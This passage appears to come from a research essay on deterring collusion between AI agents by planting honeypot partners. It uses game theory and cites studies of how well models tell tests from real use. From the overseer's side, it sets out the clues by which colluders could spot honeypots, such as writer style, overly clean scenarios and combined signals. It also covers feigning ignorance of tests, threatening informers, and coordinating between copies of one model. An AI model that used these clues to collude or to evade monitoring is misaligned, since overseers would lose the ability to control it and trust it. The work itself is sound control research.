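This changes the number of honeypots needed. When the defender makes every machine look like a honeypot, the false labels are on the normal machines, so an alarm suggests a worthwhile target. The strong detector raises that alarm on 90% of normal machines and 30% of honeypots, a likelihood ratio of only 3 instead of 7. Multiplying this ratio by G/L gives full deterrence at 67% honeypots, compared with 83% when the colluder faces undisguised partners. For the weak detector, the same calculation gives 52% instead of 63%.

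An overseer could try something similar by giving all its agents the traits that colluders associate with honeypots, without having to know which agents are genuine partners. But the genuine partners would have a reason to shed those traits or find another way to identify themselves, so the lower figures are probably too optimistic when applied to collusion.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, come closer to the overseer's position. In their game, a normal machine looks busy or quiet according to the work it does, and the defender cannot change that. Only the honeypots choose how to look. Write γ for the fraction of normal machines that look busy, A for the attacker's ratio of gain to loss on busy-looking machines, and B for the same ratio on quiet-looking ones. The game then has three regimes, with boundaries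 at

r = Aγ and r = Aγ + B(1 − γ).

If A and B both equal 15/22 and half of the normal machines look busy, the boundaries are at 25% and 41% honeypots. Below 25%, all honeypots look busy and the attacker attacks every machine. Above 25%, some honeypots have to look quiet, because if they all looked busy, the attacker would know that any quiet machine was normal and could attack it without risk. At 41%, half of the honeypots look busy and half look quiet, just like the normal machines, so the attacker learns nothing from a machine's appearance.

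The upper boundary in this example is G/L, the threshold for perfect realism. Honeypots that can match the whole range of normal behaviour remove the extra burden the signal put on the defender. For collusion, this suggests varying the honeypots. If half of genuine partners propose a plan outright and half only hint at one, an overseer whose honeypots all propose plans lets agents collude safely with the partners who hint.

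Even above 41%, attacks do not stop completely in the game that Xu and colleagues analyse. The defender spends resources to make a honeypot look busy and recovers them only when somebody attacks it. If attackers left every busy machine alone, the defender would stop making honeypots look busy, and busy machines would become safe to attack again. The attacker therefore keeps attacking busy machines with a small probability, equal to what the defender spends to make a honeypot look busy divided by what the defender gains from an attack on it. An overseer could avoid this by committing to keep honeypots looking busy even when nobody attacks them.

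## How realistic the honeypots must be

Full deterrence takes more than Λ × G/L honeypots per genuine opportunity, so the number needed is proportional to Λ. More realistic honeypots lower Λ, which means the overseer needs fewer of them. If colluders get better at recognising honeypots and Λ doubles, the overseer needs twice as many. If colluders can recognise them perfectly, Λ is infinite and no number of honeypots is enough.

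### When realism is worth its cost

If each honeypot costs c, fully protecting N genuine opportunities costs about

N × (G/L) × Λ × c.

A 1% fall in Λ reduces the number of honeypots needed by 1%. Improving realism therefore lowers the total cost as long as a 1% fall in Λ raises the cost per honeypot by less than 1%. Past that point, planting more honeypots is cheaper than making them more realistic.

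Suppose, for illustration, that a honeypot costs 1 to run and another 4/(Λ − 1) to make realistic. The second cost grows without limit as Λ approaches 1, which assumes that the last few differences are the hardest to remove. With the payoffs of the running example, protecting 100 genuine opportunities costs the following.

| Λ | Honeypots needed | Cost per honeypot | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
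| 7 | 477 | 1.67 | 795 |
| 3 | 205 | 3 | 614 |
| 2 | 136 | 5 | 682 |
| 1.5 | 102 | 9 | 920 |

The total cost is lowest at Λ = 3. At Λ = 7, lowering Λ by 1% would raise the cost per honeypot by only about 0.5%, so more realism is worth paying for. At Λ = 2, the same change would raise it by 1.6%, so the overseer has already paid for too much realism.

An overseer that doesn't know its cost curve can still set an upper limit on what to spend on realism. Perfect realism cuts the number of honeypots needed against the strong signal (Λ = 7) by a factor of seven, so it isn't worth paying more than seven times as much per honeypot to achieve it.

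Some improvements, such as a better tool for generating honeypots, are made once and then apply to every honeypot. If honeypots cost 1 each, a tool that reduces Λ from 7 to 3.5 saves about 239 when there are 100 genuine opportunities and about 23,900 when there are 10,000. Overseers with many agents therefore have more reason to invest in such tools, although honeypots from one tool may share a flaw that lets agents recognize them all.

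### From a yes-or-no reading to a score

A real colluder probably has degrees of confidence. Suppose it scores each apparent partner on how genuine the partner seems, and accepts those above some cut-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the fraction of genuine partners accepted, 1 − β, against the fraction of honeypots accepted, α, for every cut-off. Λ at a given cut-off is the slope of the line from the origin to the point for that cut-off on the curve.

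The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarises how well the score separates the two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen genuine partner scores higher than a randomly chosen honeypot. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

AUROC alone does not determine how many honeypots an overseer needs. Suppose 10% of genuine partners show a sign that no honeypot can copy, and the colluder cannot tell the other 90% from honeypots. The AUROC is 0.55, but α is 0 for a colluder that waits for the sign, so honeypots cannot deter it. Suppose instead that 10% of honeypots have an obvious flaw and the colluder cannot tell the other 90% from genuine partners. The AUROC is again 0.55, but Λ is at most 1/0.9, or 1.11, so the overseer needs at most 11% more honeypots than it would with perfect realism.

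Getting from AUROC to Λ requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The usual one is the equal-variance normal model, in which both groups have bell-shaped distributions of the same width and the averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If z is the cut-off that a fraction α of honeypots exceed, a fraction Φ(d − z) of genuine partners exceed it. The weak signal (α = 0.2, β = 0.5) fits a score with d = 0.84 and an AUROC of 0.72, while the strong signal (α = 0.1, β = 0.3) fits one with d = 1.81 and an AUROC of 0.90. With those scores, the colluder can choose other cut-offs:

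| Honeypots accepted (α) | Weak: genuine partners accepted | Weak: Λ | Strong: genuine partners accepted | Strong: Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 83% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 33% | 3.3 | 70% | 7 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 6.9 | 30% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 12 | 10% | 100 |

With the weak score, raising Λ from 2.5 to 12 means turning away almost 99% of genuine partners.

### Deterrence by degrees

In the normal model, the likelihood ratio of a score x, measured in standard deviations above the honeypot average, is exp(dx − d²/2). It has no upper limit, so some score is always high enough to justify accepting. The colluder does best by accepting whenever this ratio exceeds rL/G, which means whenever

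x > d/2 + ln(rL/G)/d.

Extra honeypots raise the cut-off, and collusion declines gradually instead of stopping at a threshold. The table gives the percentage of genuine opportunities that a colluder takes if it always uses the best cut-off.

| Honeypots per genuine opportunity | Weak score | Strong score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 76% |
| 2 | 20% | 62% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 28% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 17% |
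| 100 | almost none | 3% |

When the strong signal gave only a yes or a no, five honeypots per genuine opportunity ended collusion. A colluder that can adjust its cut-off still takes 42% of genuine opportunities at that ratio. At 20 honeypots per genuine opportunity, a colluder that met 2,000 honeypots and 100 genuine partners would accept about 6 of the honeypots and 17 of the partners, and would still gain more than it lost. The overseer has to decide how much collusion it can tolerate, which depends on whether the harm adds up across many small acts or could come from a single one.

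This result depends on the far tails of the two distributions, where an overseer has the least data, and it changes completely if honeypot scores vary more than genuine partners' scores do. Suppose the averages differ by one standard deviation of the genuine partners' scores, but the honeypot scores are spread 1.5 times as widely. The AUROC is about 0.71, close to the weak score's, but very high scores come disproportionately from honeypots, and the likelihood ratio never exceeds about 2.2. About 1.5 honeypots per genuine opportunity then deter the colluder completely. An overseer therefore gains from making a few honeypots more convincing than a typical genuine partner, even if the average honeypot remains somewhat less convincing.

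### How clues accumulate

A colluder may also collect several clues before it decides. If the clues are independent, meaning that for a given kind of partner one clue doesn't change the probability of another, Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihood ratios. Three favourable readings of the weak signal give Λ = 2.5³, or about 15.6. Only one honeypot in 125 passes all three, but seven in eight genuine partners also fail.

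The colluder need not insist on three favourable readings. How many it requires depends on how common honeypots are.

| Honeypots per genuine opportunity | Favourable readings required | Genuine opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.17 | none | 100% |
| 0.17 to 0.67 | at least one | 87.5% |
| 0.67 to 2.7 | at least two | 50% |
| 2.7 to 10.7 | all three | 12.5% |
| above 10.7 | accepts no one | 0% |

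When the agents had one clue about whether an opportunity was a honeypot, 1.7 honeypots per genuine opportunity were enough to stop all collusion. With three clues, the overseer needs 10.7, or 4.3 if it removes the difference behind one of them.

For normally distributed scores, combining n equally good, independent clues multiplies d by √n. Three such scores, each with an AUROC of 0.72, combine into one with an AUROC of about 0.85. But real clues tend to overlap. If a honeypot's phrasing and timing both look odd because the same script produced them, the second clue adds little to the first. If the errors in any two scores have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of scores would raise the AUROC only from 0.72 to 0.80.

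Longer conversations give the colluder more clues, so a honeypot that must keep up a pretence for hours has to be more realistic than one that makes a single offer. The most revealing clue matters more than the average one. A honeypot that imitates a partner's language perfectly is useless if its account name follows a pattern found only in test accounts.

### How well models recognise tests

Nobody seems to have measured how well AI agents tell planted partners from genuine ones. The closest evidence is on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 AI models 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a real need or was built to probe behaviour. The transcript's score was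 the fraction of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers chose the questions for each model separately from a pool of 20, because questions that worked well for one model could leave another near chance.

AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. All 12 models date from March 2026 or earlier, so current models may well do better. Swapping "test" and "real" doesn't change AUROC, so these values apply directly to the colluder's problem.

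In the normal model, 0.76 corresponds to d = 1.0 and 0.89 to d = 1.73. At a cut-off where models mistake 1% of tests for real transcripts, the weakest models would correctly recognise 9% of real transcripts and the strongest 28%, so Λ would be about 9 and 28 respectively. If colluders could recognise honeypots equally well, an overseer would need about 6 or 19 honeypots per genuine opportunity to make that cut-off unprofitable. Even then, a colluder could use a stricter cut-off and take about 4% or 15% of its genuine opportunities.

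This conversion is only an illustration, and Li and colleagues do not make it. A score that averages at most five answers is too coarse for such a fine cut-off, and 1% of the 413 tests is about four transcripts. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the AUROC. If it were 0.94 instead of 0.89, Λ would be about 45 and the overseer would need 31 honeypots per genuine opportunity instead of 19.

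More importantly, the benchmark covers ordinary tests, such as exam questions and coding exercises, many of which are easy to recognise. One task, building a spreadsheet, included the line "We will also grade your final message." Two of three leading models treated this as decisive evidence of a test, while the third, GPT-5.4, judged that real work also comes with review criteria. A sensible overseer would leave such a line out of a honeypot.

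Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which one AI model plays the user and the environment for another, comes closer to a planted partner. Its transcripts were among the hardest to recognise as tests, at least for GPT-5.4, which labelled 38% to 90% of them as tests, depending on the question. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 78% to 96% as tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94% to 98%.

The models in the benchmark also had advantages that a colluder may lack. They knew that some transcripts were tests, they had to answer the question, and they read each exchange after it was over. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. That limit assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. A colluder that wanted its overseer to plant unconvincing honeypots would have a reason to pretend it couldn't recognize them.

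### The writer's style is a clue

Li and colleagues found that the models' judgements of how realistic a transcript was depended partly on which model had written it. Each of six models judged about 50 real conversations from every model in the group, including itself. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use. Which model wrote the conversations explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none because all the conversations were real.

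To check whether the writers' users had simply asked for different things, the researchers cut each conversation down to the user's first message and had the judging model write its own reply. The share of variation linked to the original writer fell from 2.8%, with that writer's first reply included, to 1.0%, so most of the difference came from the style of the replies. When the judging model rewrote only the last nine messages of a conversation, the writer's identity still explained about 10% of the variation.

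A comparison between tests and real use may partly be a comparison between writers. Correcting for this raised the AUROC of the six models by 0.03 to 0.07. If an overseer runs its honeypots on one model and its working agents on another, a colluder could also learn to recognise the honeypots by their style, without noticing anything wrong with what they propose. Running both on the same model would remove this clue, but the overseer would still have to check whether the honeypots' instructions change their style.

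Checking whether agents mention being tested is a poor way to tell whether they have noticed a honeypot. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the written responses of six open-weight models with the models' internal activity. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on that activity to separate tests from real conversations. At the best layer of each model, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test questions gave no sign that the model had noticed the test. For individual questions, the probe's score and the written signs hardly correlated.

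A model can have an internal difference without using it to choose what to do. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity of four of the models towards the "test" side, the models generally mentioned tests more often, so the difference has some influence. An overseer that estimates Λ only from its agents' written suspicions will probably underestimate it.

### Building honeypots from real materials

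*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism by showing an AI judge two transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asking which was more realistic. The "realism win rate" is how often the judge picks the audit. If the judge ranks transcripts by a consistent score, this is 1 minus the AUROC, so perfect realism would give 50%.

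The audits staged debugging tasks with an impossible test, to see whether the agent would tamper with it. The win rate rose from 4.6% when the auditor had to invent everything to 32.8% when it could use real system prompts, tools and codebases. The judge had often recognized the invented audits because they were "too clean", and it gave that reason much less often for the audits that used real materials. In those audits it found slightly more inconsistencies in the simulated tools, probably because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

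These win rates correspond to AUROCs of 0.954 and 0.672. In the normal model, with the same 1% cut-off as before, Λ falls from about 52 to 4.5, and the number of honeypots per genuine opportunity falls from about 36 to 3. By the cost rule, the improvement would be worthwhile even if it made each honeypot 11 times as expensive. The exact figures are not very reliable, because they come from 50 audits, one judge and 25 transcripts of one researcher's coding sessions. But any organisation that runs coding agents already has the materials, so the improvement is probably cheap.

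Real materials help less when the situation itself is suspicious. In one audit, the agent learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent this. Even with real materials, the win rate was close to zero. Making the scenario more plausible without real materials raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the materials raised it only to 19.3%. An offer to collude against an overseer is likely to have the same problem.

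A genuine offer would look suspicious too, though, which helps the overseer. Kissane and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, and it consistently rated conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A colluder has to tell honeypots from genuine offers to collude, and comparing honeypots with everyday work probably exaggerates how easily it could do so. An overseer could get a fairer estimate by comparing its honeypots with messages from real incidents, such as those that agents exchanged before the attack on Hugging Face.

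*AutoHoney* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that plants honeypots in real software. Each honeypot gives an agent an opportunity to pursue a hidden goal, such as weakening an oversight mechanism while supposedly tidying up code. The researchers deployed these in four production codebases. Because the surrounding code is real, an agent can only recognise a honeypot by noticing something odd in the opportunity itself. Automation also reduces the work needed to make each honeypot, so the method helps with number as well as realism.

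So that some agents would take the bait, the researchers gave them conflicting goals through instructions, planted documents or cues in the code. Having a goal mattered more than which goal it was, and even the goal of promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming. Agents that recognised the test usually behaved better, but some took the honeypot anyway, so a recognisable honeypot can still catch some agents. These honeypots tempt a single agent, whereas a planted partner also has to be convincing in conversation.

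### Making real opportunities look like tests

An overseer can also reduce Λ by making real opportunities look more like honeypots. Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007) proposed this for computer networks in *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*. Attackers avoid honeypots, so a defender can protect a real machine by giving it signs of a honeypot, such as the names of known honeypot tools, slow responses or suspiciously few files.

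In their model, an attacker abandons a machine if finishing the attack would take longer than starting again elsewhere, after allowing for the chance that the machine is a honeypot. In one example, a complete attack takes 31 minutes and a honeypot is worth a fifth as much to the attacker as a normal machine. An attacker that thinks there is a 50% chance the machine is a honeypot should leave if it has more than about 18 minutes of work left. The disguise therefore only needs to make the attacker unsure while it still has that much work left.

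Fake honeypots work less well when they are common. If they make up 10% of all machines, the example attacker gains from a test that exposes them only if it takes less than about 26 seconds. Rowe and colleagues conclude that fake honeypots are very useful up to about 10%, but that attackers would find testing worthwhile at 50%. They advise defenders to make the signs of a honeypot easy to notice but hard to prove fake.

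Rowe and colleagues ran a real honeypot for 46 weeks, making little effort to hide what it was, and attacks on it declined. But new machines tend to attract more attacks simply because they are new, so attacks might have declined anyway. The researchers call the results inconclusive.

Suppose a colluder with the weak signal looks for traces of testing. It finds them in 80% of honeypots and thinks it finds them in 50% of genuine opportunities. If the overseer adds the same traces to a random fraction s of all real work, the chance that a genuine opportunity looks clean falls from 0.5 to 0.5(1 − s), and Λ falls to 2.5(1 − s). At s = 0.3, the overseer needs 1.2 honeypots per genuine opportunity instead of 1.7. At s = 0.6, the traces carry no information, and the overseer needs 0.68, as with perfect realism. Above s = 0.6, traces become evidence of a genuine opportunity and the requirement rises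 again, reaching 0.85 if all real work carries them.

This method suits features that the overseer controls, such as file names, tools and system prompts, rather than traits that genuine partners can shed. It could also backfire with agents that behave worse when they think nothing is real, since a model may misbehave in a test because it expects no consequences, as Li and colleagues point out. Such an agent sees a smaller L in the colluder's bet, so more honeypots are needed to deter it.

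Exposed honeypots can still have some value. According to *Honeypot Deception Tactics*, attackers who have found a honeypot may stay away from a real system that the defender later installs in the same place. Similarly, an overseer could later use an exposed honeypot channel for real work, and colluders there would be more likely to mistake a genuine partner for a trap.

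## Why collusion is harder when both agents must be convinced

A genuine partner has doubts too, because the overseer may have planted the agent that approaches it. Let s be the probability that a genuine partner accepts. If the partner declines, the colluder has revealed its intentions for nothing and suffers a loss x from exposure. The partner might later use what it knows, or the overseer might find the offer in a log. *Endogenous Detection of Collaborative Crime* (2012) includes a similar loss in its model of bribery. If the official takes the money but does nothing in return, the briber loses the bribe and may also face a penalty.

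### The two-sided threshold

Accepting a genuine partner is now worth sG − (1 − s)x on average, instead of G. With this in place of G, accepting after a "genuine" reading pays only while

r < Λ × [sG − (1 − s)x]/L.

A partner that follows the weak signal accepts half of the genuine colluders it meets, so s = 0.5. If exposure carries no penalty, the deterrence threshold falls from about 63% to 46%. If the penalty is 5, the bracketed term falls from 15 to 5 and the threshold falls to about 36%. A partner that follows the strong signal accepts more often, with s = 0.7. The table gives the threshold share for each case, with the ratio r in brackets.

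| Signal both agents use | Partner always accepts | Partner follows the signal, x = 0 | Partner follows the signal, x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 63% (1.70) | 46% (0.85) | 36% (0.57) |
| Strong | 83% (4.77) | 77% (3.34) | 74% (2.86) |

A better signal helps colluders in two ways, since each agent more often recognises its partner and is recognised in return. With x = 5, the partner's doubts reduce the number of honeypots needed by two thirds if both agents have the weak signal, but by only 40% if both have the strong one.

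If s is below x/(G + x), which is 25% here, the bracket is negative and accepting isn't worthwhile even without honeypots. A low s can result from the partner's signal or from the partner deliberately acting on only a few of its opportunities.

These figures assume that the two agents decide at the same time and that their readings are independent. If one agent makes an offer and the other responds, only the first risks the exposure cost. But a honeypot can make an offer every time, while a genuine partner with the weak signal makes one only half the time. Receiving an offer therefore halves the odds that the other agent is genuine, and the responder's threshold is 46%, as when x = 0.

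### How collusion tips

The value of s depends on whether the partner finds collusion worthwhile, and the partner is making the same calculation about the colluder. If all other colluders refuse, s is 0, and a colluder that accepts loses x with a genuine partner and L with a honeypot. Mutual refusal is therefore an equilibrium whenever x is positive, and also at x = 0 if there are any honeypots.

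Other equilibria exist only if honeypots are scarce enough. The table shows them for the weak signal and x = 5, except those in which agents randomise.

| Honeypot share | Policies that colluders can settle on | Genuine encounters that end in collusion |
|---|---|---|
| below 12% | accept everyone, or accept no one | 100% or 0% |
| 12% to 30% | accept everyone, follow the signal, or accept no one | 100%, 25% or 0% |
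| 30% to 36% | follow the signal, or accept no one | 25% or 0% |
| above 36% | accept no one | 0% |

When both agents follow the signal, only a quarter of genuine encounters end in collusion, because both readings have to be favourable. The last boundary falls between 56 and 57 honeypots per 100 genuine opportunities. Colluders can keep following the signal at 56, but at 57 a colluder that follows it expects a loss even if all the others follow it too. Once some stop, the rest have even less reason to continue.

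Below the threshold, collusion can also stop because some colluders become too afraid to follow the signal. With 30 honeypots per 100 genuine opportunities, following the signal pays only if at least 76% of colluders still do so. With 50 honeypots, the figure is 94%. If a well-known catch scared off one colluder in ten, collusion would become unprofitable for the others with 50 honeypots but not with 30. Collusion might not resume if the overseer then removed some honeypots, since mutual refusal would still be an equilibrium. But an overseer can't rely on this, because colluders that already trust each other can keep colluding at any honeypot share below 36%.

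In this example, colluders with the weak signal are easier to deter than colluders with no signal. Without a signal, colluders can all accept one another, so s = 1 and collusion can be worthwhile until honeypots reach 41%. At 38%, a colluder with the weak signal declines after a "honeypot" reading. Its partners expect this and also decline, so collusion collapses. The colluders would do better by agreeing to ignore the signal, but each would break the agreement after a "honeypot" reading. With these payoffs, the reversal occurs whenever x is above 3.

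### The electronic mail game

Two agents may both know that an opportunity exists and still fail to act, because each is unsure what the other knows. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) gives an extreme example. The version below uses the payoffs from the running example and the probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

Two colluders can succeed only if they act together during a gap in monitoring. There is a 49% chance of a gap, and only the first agent can see whether there is one. If both act during a gap, each gains 15. An agent that acts alone, or when there is no gap, loses 22, so acting is worthwhile only if the agent is at least 22/37, or about 59%, sure of success. When there is a gap, the first agent's computer automatically sends a message to the second's. The second agent's computer confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation,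 and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

If the second agent receives nothing, it is 99% sure that there is no gap, so it does not act. Suppose the first agent has seen a gap but received no confirmation. Either its message or the reply got lost, and a lost message is slightly more likely, because a reply can only get lost if the message arrived. The first agent is therefore less than 50% sure that the second knows about the gap, so it does not act. A second agent that received one message and nothing more is just as unsure whether its confirmation arrived. The argument repeats at every step, so the agents never act, even after 50 messages have arrived.

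This result holds only if an agent loses at least about as much from a failed attempt as it gains from a successful one. If an agent lost only 5 by acting alone, it would need to be only 25% sure of success, and the pair would act after the first message. The result therefore applies to joint sabotage, where an agent that acts alone may lose everything, but not to a cautious proposal that the agent can explain away.

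How hard it is to collude also depends on how the agents communicate. In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996), coordination almost always succeeds if the first agent sends one message and the second never replies, because the first agent is 99% sure that its message arrived and therefore acts. According to *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator that informs both agents separately can have a similar effect. A shared message board might serve as a mediator for AI agents. But *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination still breaks down when messages are timed more realistically. It also breaks down with more than two players if they meet in public but never all at once.

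### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a measure of shared confidence called common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. In the electronic mail game, the existence of the gap never becomes common p-belief for any p of 50% or more, however many messages arrive. With a single message and no reply, it becomes common 99%-belief as soon as the message arrives.

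The same measure applies to honeypots. Suppose an agent loses 22 from any failed attempt, whether the partner is a honeypot or a genuine partner that declines, so it again needs to be 59% sure of success. Both agents have the strong signal, and there are two honeypots per genuine opportunity. After a "genuine" reading, the odds of a genuine partner are 7:2, a probability of 78%. The agent would accept if a genuine partner were certain to accept too, but a genuine partner gets a "genuine" reading only 70% of the time. The agent is therefore just 54% sure that its partner is both genuine and convinced, which is below the 59% it needs. The partner is in the same position, so both refuse.

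These agents can collude only if honeypots number fewer than 1.24 per genuine opportunity, or 55% of all opportunities, planted and genuine. The two-sided formula gives the same threshold when x is 22. If neither agent worried that its partner might have doubts, the threshold would be 83%.

Monderer and Samet's measure applies well when agents choose only whether to accept or decline, but less well when collusion requires fine adjustments. Morris and Shin describe two friends who want to meet at the same point on a long street, preferably at one end in dry weather and at the other in wet weather. One sees the weather and the other has a forecast that is almost always right. However accurate the forecast, the only stable arrangement is to meet at the same point whatever the weather. Two agents that have to distort a figure by the same amount could have similar trouble varying that amount with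 circumstances.

### Global games

When collusion and refusal are both equilibria, *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) offers a way to predict which one will occur, provided each player sees the payoffs with a small error of its own. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) illustrates this with an investment game. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, while staying out pays 0. If both players know that θ = 0.4, they can either both invest or both stay out in equilibrium.

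Now suppose that each player has only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ. A player whose estimate is below 0 stays out whatever it expects the other to do. A player whose estimate is barely above 0 thinks there is almost a 50% chance that the other's estimate is below 0, so it also stays out. This makes staying out the better choice for players with slightly higher estimates, and so on upwards. Players whose estimate is above 1 always invest, and the same reasoning works downwards from there. The two lines of reasoning meet at 0.5, where a player thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out. So at θ = 0.4 both players stay out, although each would gain 0.4 if both invested.

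Colluders that privately estimate the honeypot share are in a similar position. Take perfectly realistic honeypots and x = 5. A colluder whose estimate is above 41% refuses whatever the others do. One whose estimate is 40% expects almost half of its genuine partners to have estimates above 41% and refuse, so it refuses as well. The reasoning continues down to the share at which accepting breaks even with s = 0.5:

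r = (G − x)/2L = 10/44,

which is about 0.23 honeypots per genuine opportunity, or 19%. Small private doubts about how many honeypots there are could therefore cut the threshold from 41% to 19%.

Only half of the original argument applies here. In that argument, some investors invest whatever the other does, but a colluder never gains by accepting if its partner refuses. The argument therefore still rules out collusion above 19%, which is the useful part for an overseer, but it doesn't show that collusion will happen below 19%.

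Morris and Shin point out that players can reach the same decision without this chain of reasoning, which may seem too long for real agents. Players need only treat every possible proportion of others taking part as equally likely. Morris and Shin also get the cutoff of 0.5 in a version with very many players, where the payoff depends on the proportion that invest. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extend the unique prediction to any number of players and actions, but find that it may depend on how the errors are distributed. Figures such as 19% are therefore too unreliable to use as a target for honeypots.

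### Ordinary agents as unplanned honeypots

Some of the agents a colluder approaches are neither colluders nor honeypots. An ordinary agent that reports the offer costs the colluder L, just as a honeypot would. One that declines and stays silent costs it x. If a fraction ρ of ordinary agents report, and the colluder's signal mistakes them for genuine partners as often as it does honeypots, each ordinary agent is worth

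ρ + (1 − ρ)x/L

honeypots. With ρ = 0.2 and x = 5, this is about 0.38. Suppose there is one ordinary agent for every genuine partner and both colluders have the weak signal. The overseer then has to plant only 19 honeypots per 100 genuine opportunities, instead of 57.

This is probably optimistic, because ordinary agents don't try to look like colluders. If the signal is "genuine" for only 5% of them, compared with 20% of honeypots, each ordinary agent counts for a quarter as much as a honeypot, and the overseer has to plant 48 honeypots. The overseer also can't assume that agents will report, since METR found none that did in the July 2026 incident.

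*Asymmetric Punishment as an Instrument of Corruption Control* (2016) notes that most countries punish the giver and the taker of a bribe equally, which gives both a reason to keep quiet. A lighter penalty for one side gives that side a reason to report. For AI agents, this could mean sparing an agent that accepted an offer but later reported it. The colluder would also be more reluctant to approach anyone, because a partner that accepted might still report it.

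Colluders may threaten likely informers, a problem that Chassang and Padró i Miquel study in human organisations. If the authority acts after every report and only then, the wrongdoer can work out who reported them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest making the authority's response less revealing. An overseer could, for example, delay some investigations and start others at random, though each report would then deter less.

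### Private information spoils the bargain

Two agents that trust each other still have to agree on terms. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows how an authority can obstruct agreement by keeping one side uncertain about what the other has to lose. In the model, an offender can bribe the inspector who has evidence against it. The authority detects a false report with probability q and then fires the inspector, who loses a wage w. The inspector therefore accepts any bribe above qw. If all inspectors earn the same known wage, the offender knows how much to offer.

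Suppose the offence is worth 10 to the offender, prosecution would cost the offender 40, and the authority detects half of all false reports. To deter the offence with a single wage, the authority must pay every inspector 20, so that a sufficient bribe costs the offender 10, the whole benefit. Ortner and Chassang's two-wage scheme pays 20 to a randomly chosen quarter of inspectors and nothing to the rest, without telling the offender which inspectors are paid. If the offender offers a bribe of 10, it still gains nothing. If it offers almost nothing, three quarters of inspectors accept, but the risk of prosecution from the remaining quarter costs it 10 on average, which also cancels the benefit. The average wage falls from 20 to 5, and with the best spread of wages it falls to about 2.7.

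Ortner and Chassang compare the better-paid inspectors to undercover police. In Operation Ampscam, New York City police officers served as honeypots by posing as electrical inspectors and arresting contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor had to choose between a bribe large enough to tempt any inspector and a smaller one that an undercover officer would refuse.

An overseer could do something similar by secretly auditing some agents more closely than others. A colluder would not know how large a share of the proceeds its partner needed to accept the risk. It could offer a generous share, which lowers its own G, or a small one, which lowers s. The partner could say how closely it is watched, but Ortner and Chassang find that such claims cannot be fully informative, because an inspector with little to lose can get a larger bribe by pretending to have a lot to lose.

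Secretly varying inspectors' wages can backfire if inspectors already differ in ways the offender can't see, such as how much they dislike lying. If each increase in the bribe would win over more additional inspectors than the last, the offender gains more from the inspectors who earn less than it loses from those who earn more, so equal wages deter better. Random wages deter better if each increase would win over fewer additional inspectors than the last.

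The authority may not know which case it faces, and it can't tell from the total number of reports, which can fall because crime has fallen or because bribery has risen. Ortner and Chassang instead compare the reports of inspectors who have different wages under the same policy. If some wages produce more reports while offenders behave as before, moving slightly towards those wages reduces crime. An overseer that varied its audits at random could use the same test.

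### Identical copies

The argument so far treats the two agents as strangers, but AI agents often run on the same model. An agent might then predict its partner's decision by considering what it would do itself. If this raised s to 0.9, the threshold for the weak signal would rise back from 36% to 60%, close to the 63% for a partner that always accepts. Agents that had spent hours on the July message board did join the attack readily, but nobody had planted honeypots to make them hesitate.

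Copies may also want the same things. Morris and Shin show that coordination becomes much easier when a lone attack hurts both generals equally, because refusing is then no longer safe. If both agents lose 22 when only one of them acts, an agent needs to be only 37% sure that its partner will act, instead of 59%. This is below 50%, so the breakdown in the electronic mail game need not occur.

Morris and Shin also find that agents with different interests can coordinate if they commit to a plan before they communicate. A copy that believes its choice will determine its partner's choice is in much the same position. Two copies could then ignore the weak signal and keep colluding until honeypots reached 41%. They might also make the same errors when estimating the honeypot share, whereas the global-games argument requires each agent to make its own errors.

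However, different tasks and instructions can lead copies of the same model to different decisions, and experiments are needed to find out how well AI models recognise one another. The overseer can also use a copy of the model as a honeypot, instructed to report any agent that accepts its offer. If these honeypots were indistinguishable from genuine partners, even copies that trusted each other completely would have no reason to accept once the share of honeypots exceeded the perfect-realism threshold of 41%.

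## How the overseer should set and announce the honeypot rate

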